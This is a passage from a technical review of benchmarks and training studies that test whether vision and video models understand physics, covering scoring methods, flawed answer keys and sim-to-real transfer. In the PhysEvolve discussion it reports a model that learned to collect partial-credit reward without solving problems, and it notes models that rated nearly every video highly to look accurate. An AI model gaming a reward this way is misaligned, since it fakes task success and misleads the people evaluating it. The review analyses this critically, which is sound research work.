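- **The situations are new.** Scores on PHYRE's familiar templates don't meet this condition, while its cross-template scores come closer.
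- **Different measures of the same ability agree.** V-JEPA's surprise scores and its internal representations disagree on IntPhys 2, so they can't both be good measures of what it understands.

The evidence a tester needs depends on the claim. V-JEPA 2's score on Physion supports the claim that, with a small added network, the model predicts about as accurately as people whether two simulated objects will touch. Claiming that the model has physical understanding would also require evidence that it can explain events and bring them about, and Physion tests neither ability.

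## Tests made from real footage

A film of a ball rolling off a table shows what a real ball did, so nobody has to wonder whether a physics engine got it wrong. Real footage also resembles the photographs and online videos that most current models learned from. Motamed, Culp and colleagues, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, left simulation for that second reason. They wanted to test video generators, and a generator that does badly on a rendered scene may only be thrown by how the scene looks. (IntPhys 2 tackled the same problem with more realistic rendering.)

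Filming lacks several advantages of simulation, though. A film doesn't record an object's mass or speed, so people have to work out the right answers. They also have to set up by hand any second scene that differs in one detail. Motamed and colleagues filmed some matched scenes, such as a kettlebell and a sheet of paper landing on a pillow, but ended up with only 66 scenarios, whereas CLEVR's program drew 100,000 scenes. CLEVRER's program can also rerun a collision without one of the objects, but nobody can rerun a real accident, such as a car skidding on ice, to find out what would have happened otherwise.

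### Continuing a filmed experiment

Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed and colleagues, covers solid objects, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. The researchers ran each experiment twice and filmed it with three fixed cameras. A video generator receives the first three seconds of a film, or just the last frame of that clip if it accepts only a single image, and usually a short written description. It must then generate the next five seconds. In a film of a row of dominoes with a rubber duck standing in the middle, the clip ends when the first domino has tipped but not yet touched the second.

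Because the cameras never move, a program can find motion by marking the pixels that change from one frame to the next. It then measures the overlap between the marks in the real and generated videos, which is the area marked in both divided by the area marked in either. If a ball's path covers 100 squares in each video and the paths share 50, the overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or one third. The score combines four measures:

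- Where things moved: the overlap of all the places where anything moved at any time.
- Where and when: the same overlap, worked out frame by frame.
- Where and how much: an overlap that also counts how often each place saw motion, which separates a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once.
- How it looked: the average squared difference between the pixels of the two videos, which rises if an object changes colour, for example.

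Even a careful experimenter can't make dominoes fall exactly the same way twice, so a generated video can't be expected to overlap perfectly with real footage. Motamed and colleagues therefore compare the second real take with the first and set that result to 100. To score a generator, they divide each of its three overlaps by the corresponding overlap between the real takes, average the results, and subtract the generator's extra pixel error.

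| | Where | Where and when | Where and how much | Pixel error | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second real take | 0.678 | 0.535 | 0.577 | 0.002 | 100 |
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 0.204 | 0.164 | 0.137 | 0.010 | 29.5 |
| Runway Gen 3 | 0.201 | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.015 | 22.8 |
| Sora | 0.138 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 10.0 |

VideoPoet scored highest of the eight systems. Pixel error has little effect on the score, since even Sora's lowered its total by less than three points. The score therefore mostly measures whether motion happened in the right place at the right time, so a generator can gain points without getting the event right. Stable Video Diffusion, for example, often invented objects and moved things implausibly, but it matched where motion occurred in the real footage about as well as several other systems did.

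### Do realistic videos have better physics?

Motamed and colleagues also measured how real the videos looked. They showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of the same scenario and asked which was generated. It identified Sora's videos 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so Sora's videos looked the most real, but Sora had the lowest physics score. Gemini most often identified videos from a version of Lumiere (86.9%), which had the second-highest physics score.

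Across the eight systems, those that made more realistic videos tended to do slightly worse on physics (a correlation of −0.46), but with so few systems that could easily be chance. Without Sora, the correlation is about +0.2. The experiment is good evidence that a video can look convincing and still get the physics wrong, because a few clear cases are enough to show that. For instance, when Motamed and colleagues gave Runway Gen 3 a film of a burning match going into water, a candle appeared from nowhere and lit. The experiment is much weaker evidence that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated in general.

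Sora scored low partly for a reason unrelated to physics. It often cut to a new shot although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and a cut changes most of the picture at once. People still agreed with the ranking. When they compared Sora's and VideoPoet's videos of the same events, slightly blurred to hide differences in resolution, they found VideoPoet's more plausible 19 times out of 25. When they compared a real video with a generated one, they preferred the generated one in only 3 of 200 comparisons.

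Scores on Physics-IQ have since doubled. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that the largest of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 models scored 59.7 when given video and 43.8 when given a single image. Some of the recent progress comes from choosing among several attempts. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), a second model, which predicts video in a learned representation space as V-JEPA does, guides the generator and picks the best of its videos. That method scored 62.0. A similar selection step raised Cosmos 3's score from 59.7 to 63.4, so a record on Physics-IQ may be partly due to the model that picks the videos.

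### Faults in the filmed answer key

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark with two of its original authors. Generators have to continue 198 of the videos. The written description was unclear or wrong for 69 of these, and 59 contained motion that wasn't part of the experiment. One description said that a paintbrush turned on a rotating platform, but only the brush was turning. A generator that followed the description would have rotated the platform too and lost marks for it.

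The audit also found that the formula gives some experiments more weight than others. Suppose a benchmark has two experiments, a rolling ball whose two real takes overlap by 0.9 and a splash whose takes overlap by 0.3. Physics-IQ adds up the generator's overlaps and divides by the sum for the real takes, 1.2. A generator that matches the ball as well as a second real take would, but gets the splash completely wrong, scores 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 75%. One that gets only the splash right scores 25%. Rädsch and colleagues score each video separately and then average, so both generators would get 50%. They also give the pixel error a quarter of the score.

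They then tested six generators on the old and corrected versions. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so about 4 of the 15 pairs of generators changed places. Such faults could explain a lead of a few points over a rival, but the rise from 30 to 60 on the original benchmark is far too large for that.

### Multiple-choice questions about clips and photographs

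PhysBench tests whether vision-language models can answer questions about physical events, rather than whether a generator can continue them. Chow, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *PhysBench*, collected 10,002 questions, each with four options. They took the images and videos from the internet, their own filming and simulators, so PhysBench is only partly a test on real footage. Human annotation took 4,000 hours. The questions fall into four groups:

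- Properties of objects, such as which of two balls is more elastic or which liquid flows most easily.
- Relations between objects, such as which is closest to the camera or which car is faster.
- The scene, such as how a lamp has moved or whether someone added hot or cold water.
- Dynamics, such as which can a thrown ball will land in, or the order of steps for packing a perfume bottle in a gift box.

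| Correct (%) | Properties | Relations | Scene | Dynamics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.9 | 64.8 | 30.2 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.3 | 63.6 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 49.1 |
| People | 97.1 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 95.9 |

GPT-4o was the best of 75 models, most of which scored around 40%. Even the good models did little better than guessing on the scene questions, which often require comparing one moment with another. The three open models that Chow and colleagues tested with different numbers of video frames did about as well with one frame as with many.

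The researchers also had experts sort the models' mistakes on 500 questions by cause. For GPT-4o, 37% came from misreading the image, 34% from missing knowledge, and only 14% from faulty reasoning. This agrees with the results on Dan's CLEVR-like scenes, where models reasoned well once they had the coordinates.

Scores rose in 2026 but stayed far below the human level. Wizwand's *Physical Perception on PhysBench* (2026), a web page that collects published results, ranked GPT-5 first in February with 64.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash second with 56.4. In April, *PhysNote* (2026) reported 56.7% for a system that writes notes about physics to use later. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and current leading models would probably score higher. Some groups have raised PhysBench scores by training models in simulators, but part of the gain may come from the PhysBench items that are themselves simulated.

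### Physics in metres and seconds

A score such as 60 out of 100 doesn't tell an engineer how far a model's physics is from the real thing. The researchers behind *WorldBench* therefore measure physical constants in generated videos. For gravity, they filmed objects falling in front of a checkerboard at a known distance, so that a program could convert pixels into metres. A generator continues the clip, a tracking program follows the object, and a curve fitted to its positions gives its acceleration. On the real films, this method gave 9.78 metres per second squared, very close to the true 9.81. For a block that slides down a ramp of angle *θ* with acceleration *a*, the coefficient of friction is:

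*μ* = (*g* sin *θ* − *a*) ÷ (*g* cos *θ*)

The generated objects usually followed the right kind of path but at the wrong speed. One version of Cosmos-1 made falling objects accelerate at 4.2 metres per second squared on average, so a one-metre drop would take 0.69 seconds instead of 0.45. The generators' results also varied widely between clips of the same kind. They were worst at viscosity, measured from how fast a steel ball sinks. Honey is more than ten times as viscous as glycerine, but the generators hardly distinguished the liquids. They did better with friction, usually giving rubber more than plastic.

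This method works only for a few laboratory set-ups. Nobody can measure the forces on a teddy bear from an ordinary video of it falling off a bench. In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) got round this by rebuilding 53 real places in three dimensions from photographs, adding scanned household objects, and moving the objects with a physics simulator. The videos look fairly real, and every mass, speed and force in them is known. OpenEQA's scanned buildings are a similar compromise, but nothing in them moves.

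Cavada and colleagues generated 141,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 56 vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. These two commercial models scored highest but had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as the others. Most of the others scored 25% to 35%, where chance is 25%. Models averaged 42.6% when asked what an object was made of, while their scores for properties such as density ranged from 23.6% to 34.0%. Many of the same models do reasonably well on general tests of common sense. Across 41 models, scores on eight such tests correlated strongly with scores on NewtPhys's questions about space and viewpoint (0.72) but weakly with scores on its questions about materials (0.39) and mechanics (0.36).

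The low scores are hard to interpret because Cavada and colleagues leave human testing to later work, and people might do badly too. The researchers varied each object's physical properties within a plausible range, so two teddy bears that looked the same could have different densities, and a viewer could tell them apart only by how they moved. Telling the models an object's approximate mass helped nearly as much as giving the exact figure, which suggests that the models struggled partly because such quantities are hard to see.

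NewtPhys also includes a test with altered gravity, which could not be filmed on Earth. Cavada and colleagues trained small networks to estimate the strength of gravity from the representations of ten vision models, using videos with normal gravity. They then varied gravity from a tenth to twice its usual strength. The networks still got its direction right, but their error in its strength roughly doubled for six of the ten models. Ordinary footage can't distinguish a network that measures gravity from one that always gives Earth's value.

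### Do filmed and simulated scores agree?

If simulated tests measure an ability that carries over to the real world, a model that does well on simulated scenes should do well on filmed ones. Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsMind*, tested this directly. Their benchmark covers three principles from school physics: how an object's centre of mass affects its balance, when a lever balances, and how an object at rest tends to stay put when someone whips away the paper beneath it. They filmed each on a tabletop and also simulated it in two dimensions. For the centre of mass, they compared nine models on matched scenes:

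| Correct (%) | Filmed | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| o4-mini | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 32.5 |
| Grok 4 | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 35.0 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0 | 37.5 |

Both the scores and the rankings differ between the simulated and filmed scenes. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.02, so a model's rank on the simulated scenes is almost no help in predicting its rank on the filmed ones. Mak and colleagues suggest that the commercial models did better on film because they learned from web images, which look more like a real tabletop than a drawing.

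However, the sample is small. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 questions in each column. With 40 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will typically score about 8 points above or below that. Much of the reshuffling in the middle of the ranking could therefore be luck, but GPT-5's drop of 35 points is too large for that. The simulated scenes were also flat diagrams, so the result is weak evidence about realistic 3D simulation. DeepSeek-R1, a text model, beat GPT-5 on these diagrams, so the wording of the questions may give some answers away.

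Mak and colleagues made the same comparison for seven video generators, measuring how well the generated object overlapped the real one. Six of the seven did better on the simulated scenes than on film, the opposite of the result for the commercial question-answering models. The rankings on simulated scenes and film agreed somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.5, but the best overlap on film was only 0.16.

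The WorldBench researchers reached a more encouraging conclusion. They found that models performed similarly on filmed and simulated clips, and inferred that poor physics, not unfamiliar images, explains the low scores. For their broader measure, the overlap between objects in the real and generated videos, that is fair. One version of Cosmos-1 averaged 0.41 on film and 0.42 in simulation, for example, and Cosmos-2.5 averaged 0.34 and 0.35. But their own measurements of gravity don't fit the conclusion:

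| Average acceleration in free fall (m/s²) | Filmed | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Cosmos-1, autoregressive | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| Cosmos-1, diffusion | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Cosmos-2, small | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| Cosmos-2, large | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Cosmos-2.5 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

The two models that were most accurate on filmed drops were the least accurate on simulated ones. The results behind each average vary widely, so the exact order means little, but a developer who chose the model that did best on simulated drops would have picked one that made filmed objects fall at half speed.

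### What real footage leaves open

A good score on real footage isn't conclusive, because a model can take shortcuts with real images too. *PhysVista*, a benchmark from October 2026, argues that models can answer many of PhysBench's questions from the wording, without the video. PhysBench's own evidence is mixed. When Chow and colleagues made GPT-4o reason purely in language, its score on dynamics fell from 46.9% to 33.6%, so the images helped there, but its score on the scene questions didn't fall.

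Cavada and colleagues tested for the same problem by hiding the object that a question was about, and 12 of 31 models did better without it. The other 19 did not improve, which suggests that most models got something from the object, but a model that can guess a board game's mass without seeing it is using general knowledge. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked models more than 3,300 questions with numerical answers about videos, and found that the models relied more on memorised facts than on the video.

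PhysVista excludes questions that a model could answer without seeing the footage, and current models still do poorly on parts of it. Claude Opus 5.5 put shuffled frames in order 91% of the time but correctly predicted what would happen next only 59% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 83% and 47%. Both models scored 35% on estimating the relative size of two objects.

Real footage can also create a shortcut. In one PhysVista task, models rate the physical plausibility of real and AI-generated videos from 1 to 5, and the correct rating for every real video is 5. Kimi K2.5 and the small model Qwen3-VL-8B gave most videos a 5, whether real or generated, so they looked accurate on the real ones without judging their plausibility. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 tended towards the lowest rating and did very badly on the real videos.

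Tests made from real footage can also have uncertain answers. PhysVista includes questions about what would have happened if, say, a road had been cobbled instead of icy, and no footage shows the outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and ranked the possible answers, and people then checked them. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol scored 50% and 45% on these questions, but some of their errors may be disagreements with Gemini that only a physical test could settle.

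Finally, a model may have been trained on the test. PhysBench took many of its clips from the internet, where model developers also find their training data. Motamed and colleagues filmed new experiments for Physics-IQ that were in no model's training set, but they later published the videos, and Rädsch and colleagues note that Physics-IQ scores now influence how companies develop their generators. Meta's *Leaderboard* keeps private the answers to 793 pairs of questions about real footage from a benchmark called CausalVQA. This works for questions in words, but in a test like Physics-IQ the answer is the rest of the film, so keeping it private means filming new experiments and never releasing the last five seconds.

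## Whether training on simulated scenes carries over to new tasks and real images

Researchers test whether learning from simulated scenes carries over by training a model in a simulator and then testing it on something the simulator didn't contain, such as a photograph or a different task. Mak and colleagues compared models' scores on filmed and simulated scenes, which shows whether the two kinds of test agree, but not whether a model can use what it learned from simulated scenes elsewhere.

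### From simulated towers to painted wooden blocks

Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, using a video-game engine to build 180,000 towers of two, three or four coloured blocks, about half of which fell. They varied the camera position, lighting and background from tower to tower, because a network that has seen many backgrounds is less likely to depend on any one of them. They then trained networks to judge from a picture of the standing tower whether it would fall.

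For the test on real images, Lerer and colleagues spray-painted four wooden cubes and filmed 493 towers in front of a white bedsheet. They held a pole against the top block and quickly pulled it away, which let the unstable towers fall. They did the same with the stable towers so that the pole's presence would not indicate which towers would fall.

| Correct (%) | Simulated towers | Real towers |
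|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on raw pixels | 52.9 | 49.3 |
| Simple classifier on features learned from photographs | 65.8 | 62.5 |
| GoogLeNet, trained only on simulated towers | 86.5 | 59.2 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on photographs first | 86.5 | 69.0 |
| PhysNet, which also predicts where the blocks will go | 89.1 | 66.7 |

The better GoogLeNet scored 36.5 points above chance (50%) in simulation and 19 points above it on real towers, where scores are uncertain by about two points. It therefore kept about half of its advantage over chance.

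The two versions of GoogLeNet had identical scores in simulation but were almost 10 points apart on real towers. The better one had first been trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Even the classifier in the second row, which only learned how to weigh features from a network already trained on photographs, got 62.5% of the real towers right. The networks learned to judge towers in simulation, but this ability transferred well to real images only when they had already been trained on photographs.

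Unfamiliar images may not explain the whole drop. The wooden cubes were slightly imperfect, and the researchers hadn't matched their physical properties to those of the simulated blocks. PhysNet tended to overestimate how stable the real towers were. It did about as well as ten human volunteers on the real towers, though it had beaten all of them on the simulated ones.

Lerer and colleagues also left some tower heights out of the training. A GoogLeNet that had never seen a four-block tower judged 71.3% of simulated ones correctly, compared with 82.3% for a network that had. This is good evidence that the networks hadn't just memorised whole towers. When they covered parts of a picture with a grey patch, PhysNet's prediction depended most on the unstable joins and the blocks that held a tower up. All of these tests used the same question, though, so they don't show whether the network could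 use what it had learned for anything else.

### Trial and reward against worked examples

Vision-language models have the same difficulty beyond their training task. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained such models on correct answers to questions about intuitive physics and cause and effect. The models improved on the kind of question they were trained on, but not reliably on images with a different look or on other kinds of task.

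Several of the same researchers then asked whether the models needed to try things out instead of copying answers, as the embodiment hypothesis would suggest. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, they rendered towers of coloured cubes with one block out of place and set four tasks:

- Say whether a tower with a displaced top block is stable.
- Say how far to slide that top block sideways to make the tower as stable as possible.
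- Say how far to slide a block lying on the floor so that it lines up with the tower.
- Give both the sideways distance and the height needed to put the floor block on top.

Separate copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, were trained on 10,000 pictures for each task. Some copies learned from pictures paired with the right answers. The others wrote 16 answers to each picture and received a reward for each answer, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely.

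On the stability question, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an unreadable one −1. For the sliding tasks, the reward depended on *d*, the distance between the block's final position and the ideal one:

reward = 20 × e^(−*d*²) if the tower stands, or 2 × e^(−*d*²) − 2 if it doesn't

A perfect placement scores 20 points. A placement half a unit off scores about 15.6 if the tower stands, and any placement that leaves the tower unstable scores between −2 and 0. An unreadable answer loses 5 points.

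| Trained on | Tested on | Trial and reward | Worked examples | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Stability | 0.943 | 0.969 | 1 |
| Sliding the top block | Stability | 0.788 | 0.624 | 1 |
| Sliding the top block | Sliding the top block | 19.999 | 20 | 20 |
| Stability | Sliding the top block | 10.6 | 12.2 | 20 |
| Sliding the top block | Sliding the floor block | −0.15 | −0.26 | 20 |

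Both methods brought the models close to the maximum score on the task they were trained on, but neither produced a model that reliably did well on the others. Some skill carried over between judging the top block and sliding it, since both depend on how far the block sticks out. The scores of 10.6 and 12.2 are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered 0, leaving the block where it was, would also earn points on every tower that was already stable.

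The most striking failure is in the last row. Both tasks show a tower with one misplaced block, and the answer to both is a single number that brings the block to the centre, but the floor block has further to go. Models that placed the top block almost perfectly scored about as badly on the floor block as if they had brought the tower down every time. They had learned to centre a block only over the distances in their training pictures.

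The researchers also showed the models 100 of Lerer and colleagues' photographs. The models trained on stability got 60% right after trial and reward and 59% after worked examples, both below the human average. With only 100 photographs, the margin is about five points either way, so these models probably did slightly better than chance. Models trained to slide the top block got 57% and 53%, respectively.

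GoogLeNet had scored higher, at 69%, on the same kind of photograph ten years earlier. Differences in the training pictures may explain the gap. Lerer and colleagues varied the camera, lighting and background and arranged the blocks at random. The 2026 study kept the camera angle and block size fixed, and only one block in each tower was ever out of place. It also used 10,000 pictures for each task instead of well over 100,000. GoogLeNet's score comes from the full set of 493 photographs, so the comparison is approximate.

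### What the models held before any training

Simple classifiers could predict a tower's stability from the original model's internal activity just as well as from that of the models trained on towers. But the original model was much less accurate when it had to answer in words.

The researchers see this as evidence that the models have an ability they fail to use, but their own explanation of the classifiers' success weakens that interpretation. The camera never moves and only the top block is displaced, so a few pixels along the middle of the image are enough to tell whether the tower is stable. The classifiers may have relied on those pixels as preserved in the model's encoding of the image. Their success would then show only that the model encodes the block's position, not that it encodes anything about balance.

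An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed better evidence of hidden learning. After it had learned to slide the top block, the researchers trained it for 100 more steps on the stability question. It reached about 80% if it had first learned from worked examples, and it learned faster than a model without the sliding practice. Part of this advantage came from knowing how to format an answer, but a gap remained even when both models used the right format.

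Several changes failed to broaden what the models learned. When the researchers trained the older model for 48,000 steps instead of 10,000, its slight transfer disappeared. They taught it to slide the floor block and then to judge the stability of towers with a displaced top block, but it still couldn't slide the top block. They also showed Qwen3-VL-8B the results of two earlier moves before asking for a third. It mastered that version but couldn't do the single-picture version. The model didn't choose the earlier moves, so this experiment doesn't test whether choosing actions helps.

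### Less transfer with each step away from training

Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, measured how a model's performance changes as the test moves further from the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge simulated stacks of two to six objects from the ShapeStacks benchmark. They first trained it on 3,000 explanations written by OpenAI's o4-mini, then used the rest of the training stacks to train it with a reward for correct answers.

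| Correct (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New ShapeStacks towers | 52.2 | 77.1 |
| Flat, two-dimensional towers | 51.0 | 65.8 |
| Physion's scenes about support | 50.4 | 50.9 |

The trained model matched a human expert on ShapeStacks (77.9%) and beat OpenAI's o3 (64.1%). It kept more than half of its gain from training when the towers were shown as flat drawings. The gain disappeared on Physion, where the model has to predict what happens after something sets a scene in motion.

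Training on other kinds of reasoning didn't help with the towers either. Han and colleagues tested two variants of the same model, one that other researchers had trained on spatial reasoning and one trained on reasoning in subjects such as mathematics. The variants scored 52.2% and 52.1% on ShapeStacks, about the same as the original.

Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues (2024), in *Physics Context Builders*, found a similar gap between describing a tower and judging whether it would stand. They trained a small model, PaliGemma-3B, on questions about simulated stacks. Trained only on questions about what was in the picture, the model learned to answer them perfectly, but its accuracy on whether the tower would stand stayed at 39.1%. Training on all the questions raised that accuracy to 87.6%.

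Balazadeh and colleagues also photographed 20 stacks of 3D-printed objects. The trained model judged 13 of them correctly (65%), the same as a ready-made version of PaliGemma without the tower training. The trained model spread its mistakes more evenly between standing and falling towers, so it probably relied less on favouring one answer. Balazadeh and colleagues call the transfer from simulation to reality a success, but this improvement is small, and 20 photographs are too few to measure it well.

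The main idea was to have the small model write a description of the scene, which a larger model reads along with the picture before answering. In simulation, this raised three larger models' accuracy on tower stability by 24 to 32 points. On the photographs, GPT-4o rose from 55% to 70%, GPT-4o-mini rose from 37% to 40%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 60% to 58%. GPT-4o's gain amounts to three more photographs answered correctly, so it could easily be luck.

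### Training on a wider range of physics

Other researchers report more encouraging results from training models on many kinds of scene instead of one. Swastik R and Natesha B V (2026), in *Synthetic Physics as Supervision*, trained Qwen3-VL-30B on 14,597 simulated scenes and tested it on PhysBench, which uses real photographs and videos along with some simulated ones. Its score rose from 40.7% to 47.6%. It improved on 27 of the 39 subtasks and did no better on the other 12. The whole process cost less than $30.

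The *PhysSim VLM Dataset* has six kinds of scene. Three involve solid objects, with questions about when two objects will collide, whether a pile is stable and where a projectile will go. The other three involve fluids, with questions about which way a fluid flows, which of two fluids is more viscous and how high the fluid level is. In a typical item, the model sees about half a second of video of two spheres approaching each other and has to say when they will touch. The answers come directly from the simulator.

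The largest gain, 20 points, was on PhysBench's scene questions, such as those about lamps and water temperature. If PhysBench's four groups of questions were equally large, the scene questions would account for about five points of the seven-point overall gain, and the other three groups would have gained about 2.5 points each on average. None of the six kinds of training scene is about lamps or temperature. The model may have learned something general, such as comparing video frames carefully. It may also have learned to answer in the expected form.

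Swastik and Natesha found that the gains depended on how physically accurate the training data was, which is evidence against the idea that the model only learned a format. This dependence doesn't explain why the gains were largest on questions the simulations barely cover.

In *PhysEvolve*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B help create its own training scenes. The model writes a short program for a scene with flying, colliding or sliding objects, and a physics engine runs it. For some questions, the engine reruns the scene with one object removed to determine what would have happened without it. The model then watches the original scene and answers a multiple-choice question, earning a reward only for the correct option.

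| Correct (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| PhysBench, all questions | 52.9 | 53.5 |
| PhysBench, throwing | 46.1 | 54.9 |
| PhysBench, judgement | 34.9 | 40.0 |
| ContPhy (simulated cloth, rope, fluids and soft objects) | 37.1 | 39.5 |
| CausalPhys (real videos) | 53.9 | 54.5 |

Training probably did improve the model's answers to questions about throwing. The trained model got 69 of those questions right that the original model had missed, and missed 33 that the original had got right. But the overall score on PhysBench barely changed, because most of its questions are about things the training scenes didn't cover.

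The biggest gain was on a small group of ContPhy questions about getting something into a pit, where the score rose from 20% to 44%. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned an abstract skill, since it trained only on rigid objects. But the training included almost the same question, which wall to remove so that a ball lands in a pit, and the model succeeded in applying what it had practised to new materials.

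Hu and colleagues' results on real video are much weaker. An earlier version of the training, which they present as a failure, reached 55.8% on CausalPhys, compared with 54.5% for the finished version. The earlier version gave partial credit for near misses, and the model learned to earn it without solving the problems. For example, when asked what conditions led to an event, it often replied that an object had started at rest. It earned two thirds of the maximum reward on these questions but was exactly right only 6.6% of the time. Because this flawed training scored higher than the finished version on real videos, gains of a point or two there are weak evidence of better physical reasoning.

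Training in simulators has also helped models with physics problems written in words. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) had a program connect mechanical parts at random, simulate the result and write questions about it. They then discarded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. Models with 3 to 32 billion parameters improved by 5 to 10 points on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. Written problems describe the objects and forces, so these gains are evidence that simulation can improve calculation, but they don't show whether a model can apply physics to what it sees.

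### Why the results seem to clash

One model can slide one block perfectly but fail with another, while a different model improves on thousands of questions about the real world. These results seem to conflict partly because the researchers defined success differently. The block-tower researchers wanted models that could reliably do related tasks, whereas Swastik and Natesha tested whether a score went up. Their model gained seven points but still got more than half of the questions wrong. If any improvement counts, the tower models had also learned something that carried over, since they scored 60% on photographs, where chance was 50%.

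The size of the gain on PhysBench is uncertain too. Hu and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-8B at 52.9% and Qwen3-VL-32B at 60.9% without special training. Swastik and Natesha's larger model, at 30B, rose from 40.7% to 47.6% with training, still below Hu and colleagues' 8B score. The 30B and 32B models have different designs, so they needn't score the same, but a 20-point gap before training suggests the two groups ran the test differently. If the 30B model started low because of the prompt, the number of video frames or the way the program read its answers, some of the gain may have come from getting used to the test.

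The studies with the clearest failures trained models on one kind of scene, while those with gains on large benchmarks used several. This fits the results on PHYRE, where systems trained on 20 kinds of puzzle did far worse on the other five. More variety could push a model towards general rules, or it could just make it more likely that a test question resembles something in the training. Hu and colleagues' results mostly fit the second explanation, since the gains on PhysBench came largely on the kinds of event the model had practised. Swastik and Natesha's gain on scene questions fits the first better, though it may not be a gain in physics at all.

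Model size doesn't explain much within the range tested. The block-tower researchers repeated part of their experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, slightly larger than the one that gained on PhysBench. Training by trial and reward still produced no meaningful transfer, and training on worked examples produced a little, from sliding the top block to judging stability. None of these groups trained a leading commercial model, which might generalise better from the same scenes.

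A model can have a skill but score badly because it answers in the wrong format. Copies of Qwen3-VL-8B that had learned by trial to give two numbers scored −0.26 on the yes-or-no stability question, but 5,770 of their 10,000 answers were unreadable, and 74% of the readable ones were right. Format can't explain the failure with the floor block, where the model only had to give one number, as before. Format could also produce an apparent gain if a model starts with many unreadable answers and training teaches it to answer properly. Publishing the share of readable answers before and after training would show how much format affects the scores.

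Han and colleagues' results make distance between training and test the most convincing explanation for how well training transfers. Their model gained 25 points on new towers, 15 on flat ones and almost nothing on moving scenes. Hu and colleagues' model also did best on familiar questions, even with new materials. But researchers judge distance by eye. Sliding a block from the floor looks very close to sliding one from the top of a tower, yet transfer there failed completely. A model may treat two tasks as unrelated because the right answers are larger numbers than any it has given before.

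The block-tower study compared two sizes of model using the same training task and tests, but none of these studies reports a similar comparison of narrow and broad sets of training scenes. Such an experiment would train some copies of one model on 15,000 towers and others on 15,000 scenes of many kinds, with the same answer format and amount of training. All the copies would then be tested on new towers, photographs of towers, the sliding tasks and PhysBench. If the broadly trained copies also did better on the sliding tasks, which appear in neither training set, they would have learned something general from the variety. Other copies could train on the varied scenes with the answers shuffled, so that they learned the format but no physics. Subtracting their gain on PhysBench from that of the broadly trained copies would show how much of the improvement came from more than learning the format.

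## Whether scores in simulation predict how robots perform

Tests on robots are slow and need a person standing by, so researchers would like to make most comparisons between control systems in simulation. That works only if the systems rank in roughly the same order in simulation as on physical robots. Two systems can both do much worse on a real floor, and the simulator is still useful for choosing between them if the one that did better in simulation also does better on the robot.

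### Measuring the agreement

To check this, researchers test several systems in both places and usually calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. For each system, let *a* be its simulated score minus the average simulated score, and *b* its real score minus the average real score. Then:

*r* = (sum of *a* × *b*) ÷ √(sum of *a*² × sum of *b*²)

The result is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and near 0 if they have no linear relation. Suppose four systems try to clear a table with a real robot, and two simulators imitate the job:

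| Invented success rates (%) | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 38 | 80 |
| System B | 76 | 40 | 40 |
| System C | 40 | 20 | 76 |
| System D | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Simulator Y's scores are more accurate, with an average error of 18 points compared with 27 for X, but *r* is 0.99 for X and 0.48 for Y. For Y, the products of *a* and *b* add up to 1,216 and each sum of squares is 2,512, so *r* is 1,216 ÷ 2,512. Someone who trusts X will choose B over A and lose 4 points on the real robot, while someone who trusts Y will choose C over B and lose 36.

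### Agents that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared simulated and real performance in navigation, which EQA agents also need. They used Habitat, a simulator that loads 3D scans of real buildings, to train nine agents to reach a point given its distance and direction. They then ran the same agents on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot.

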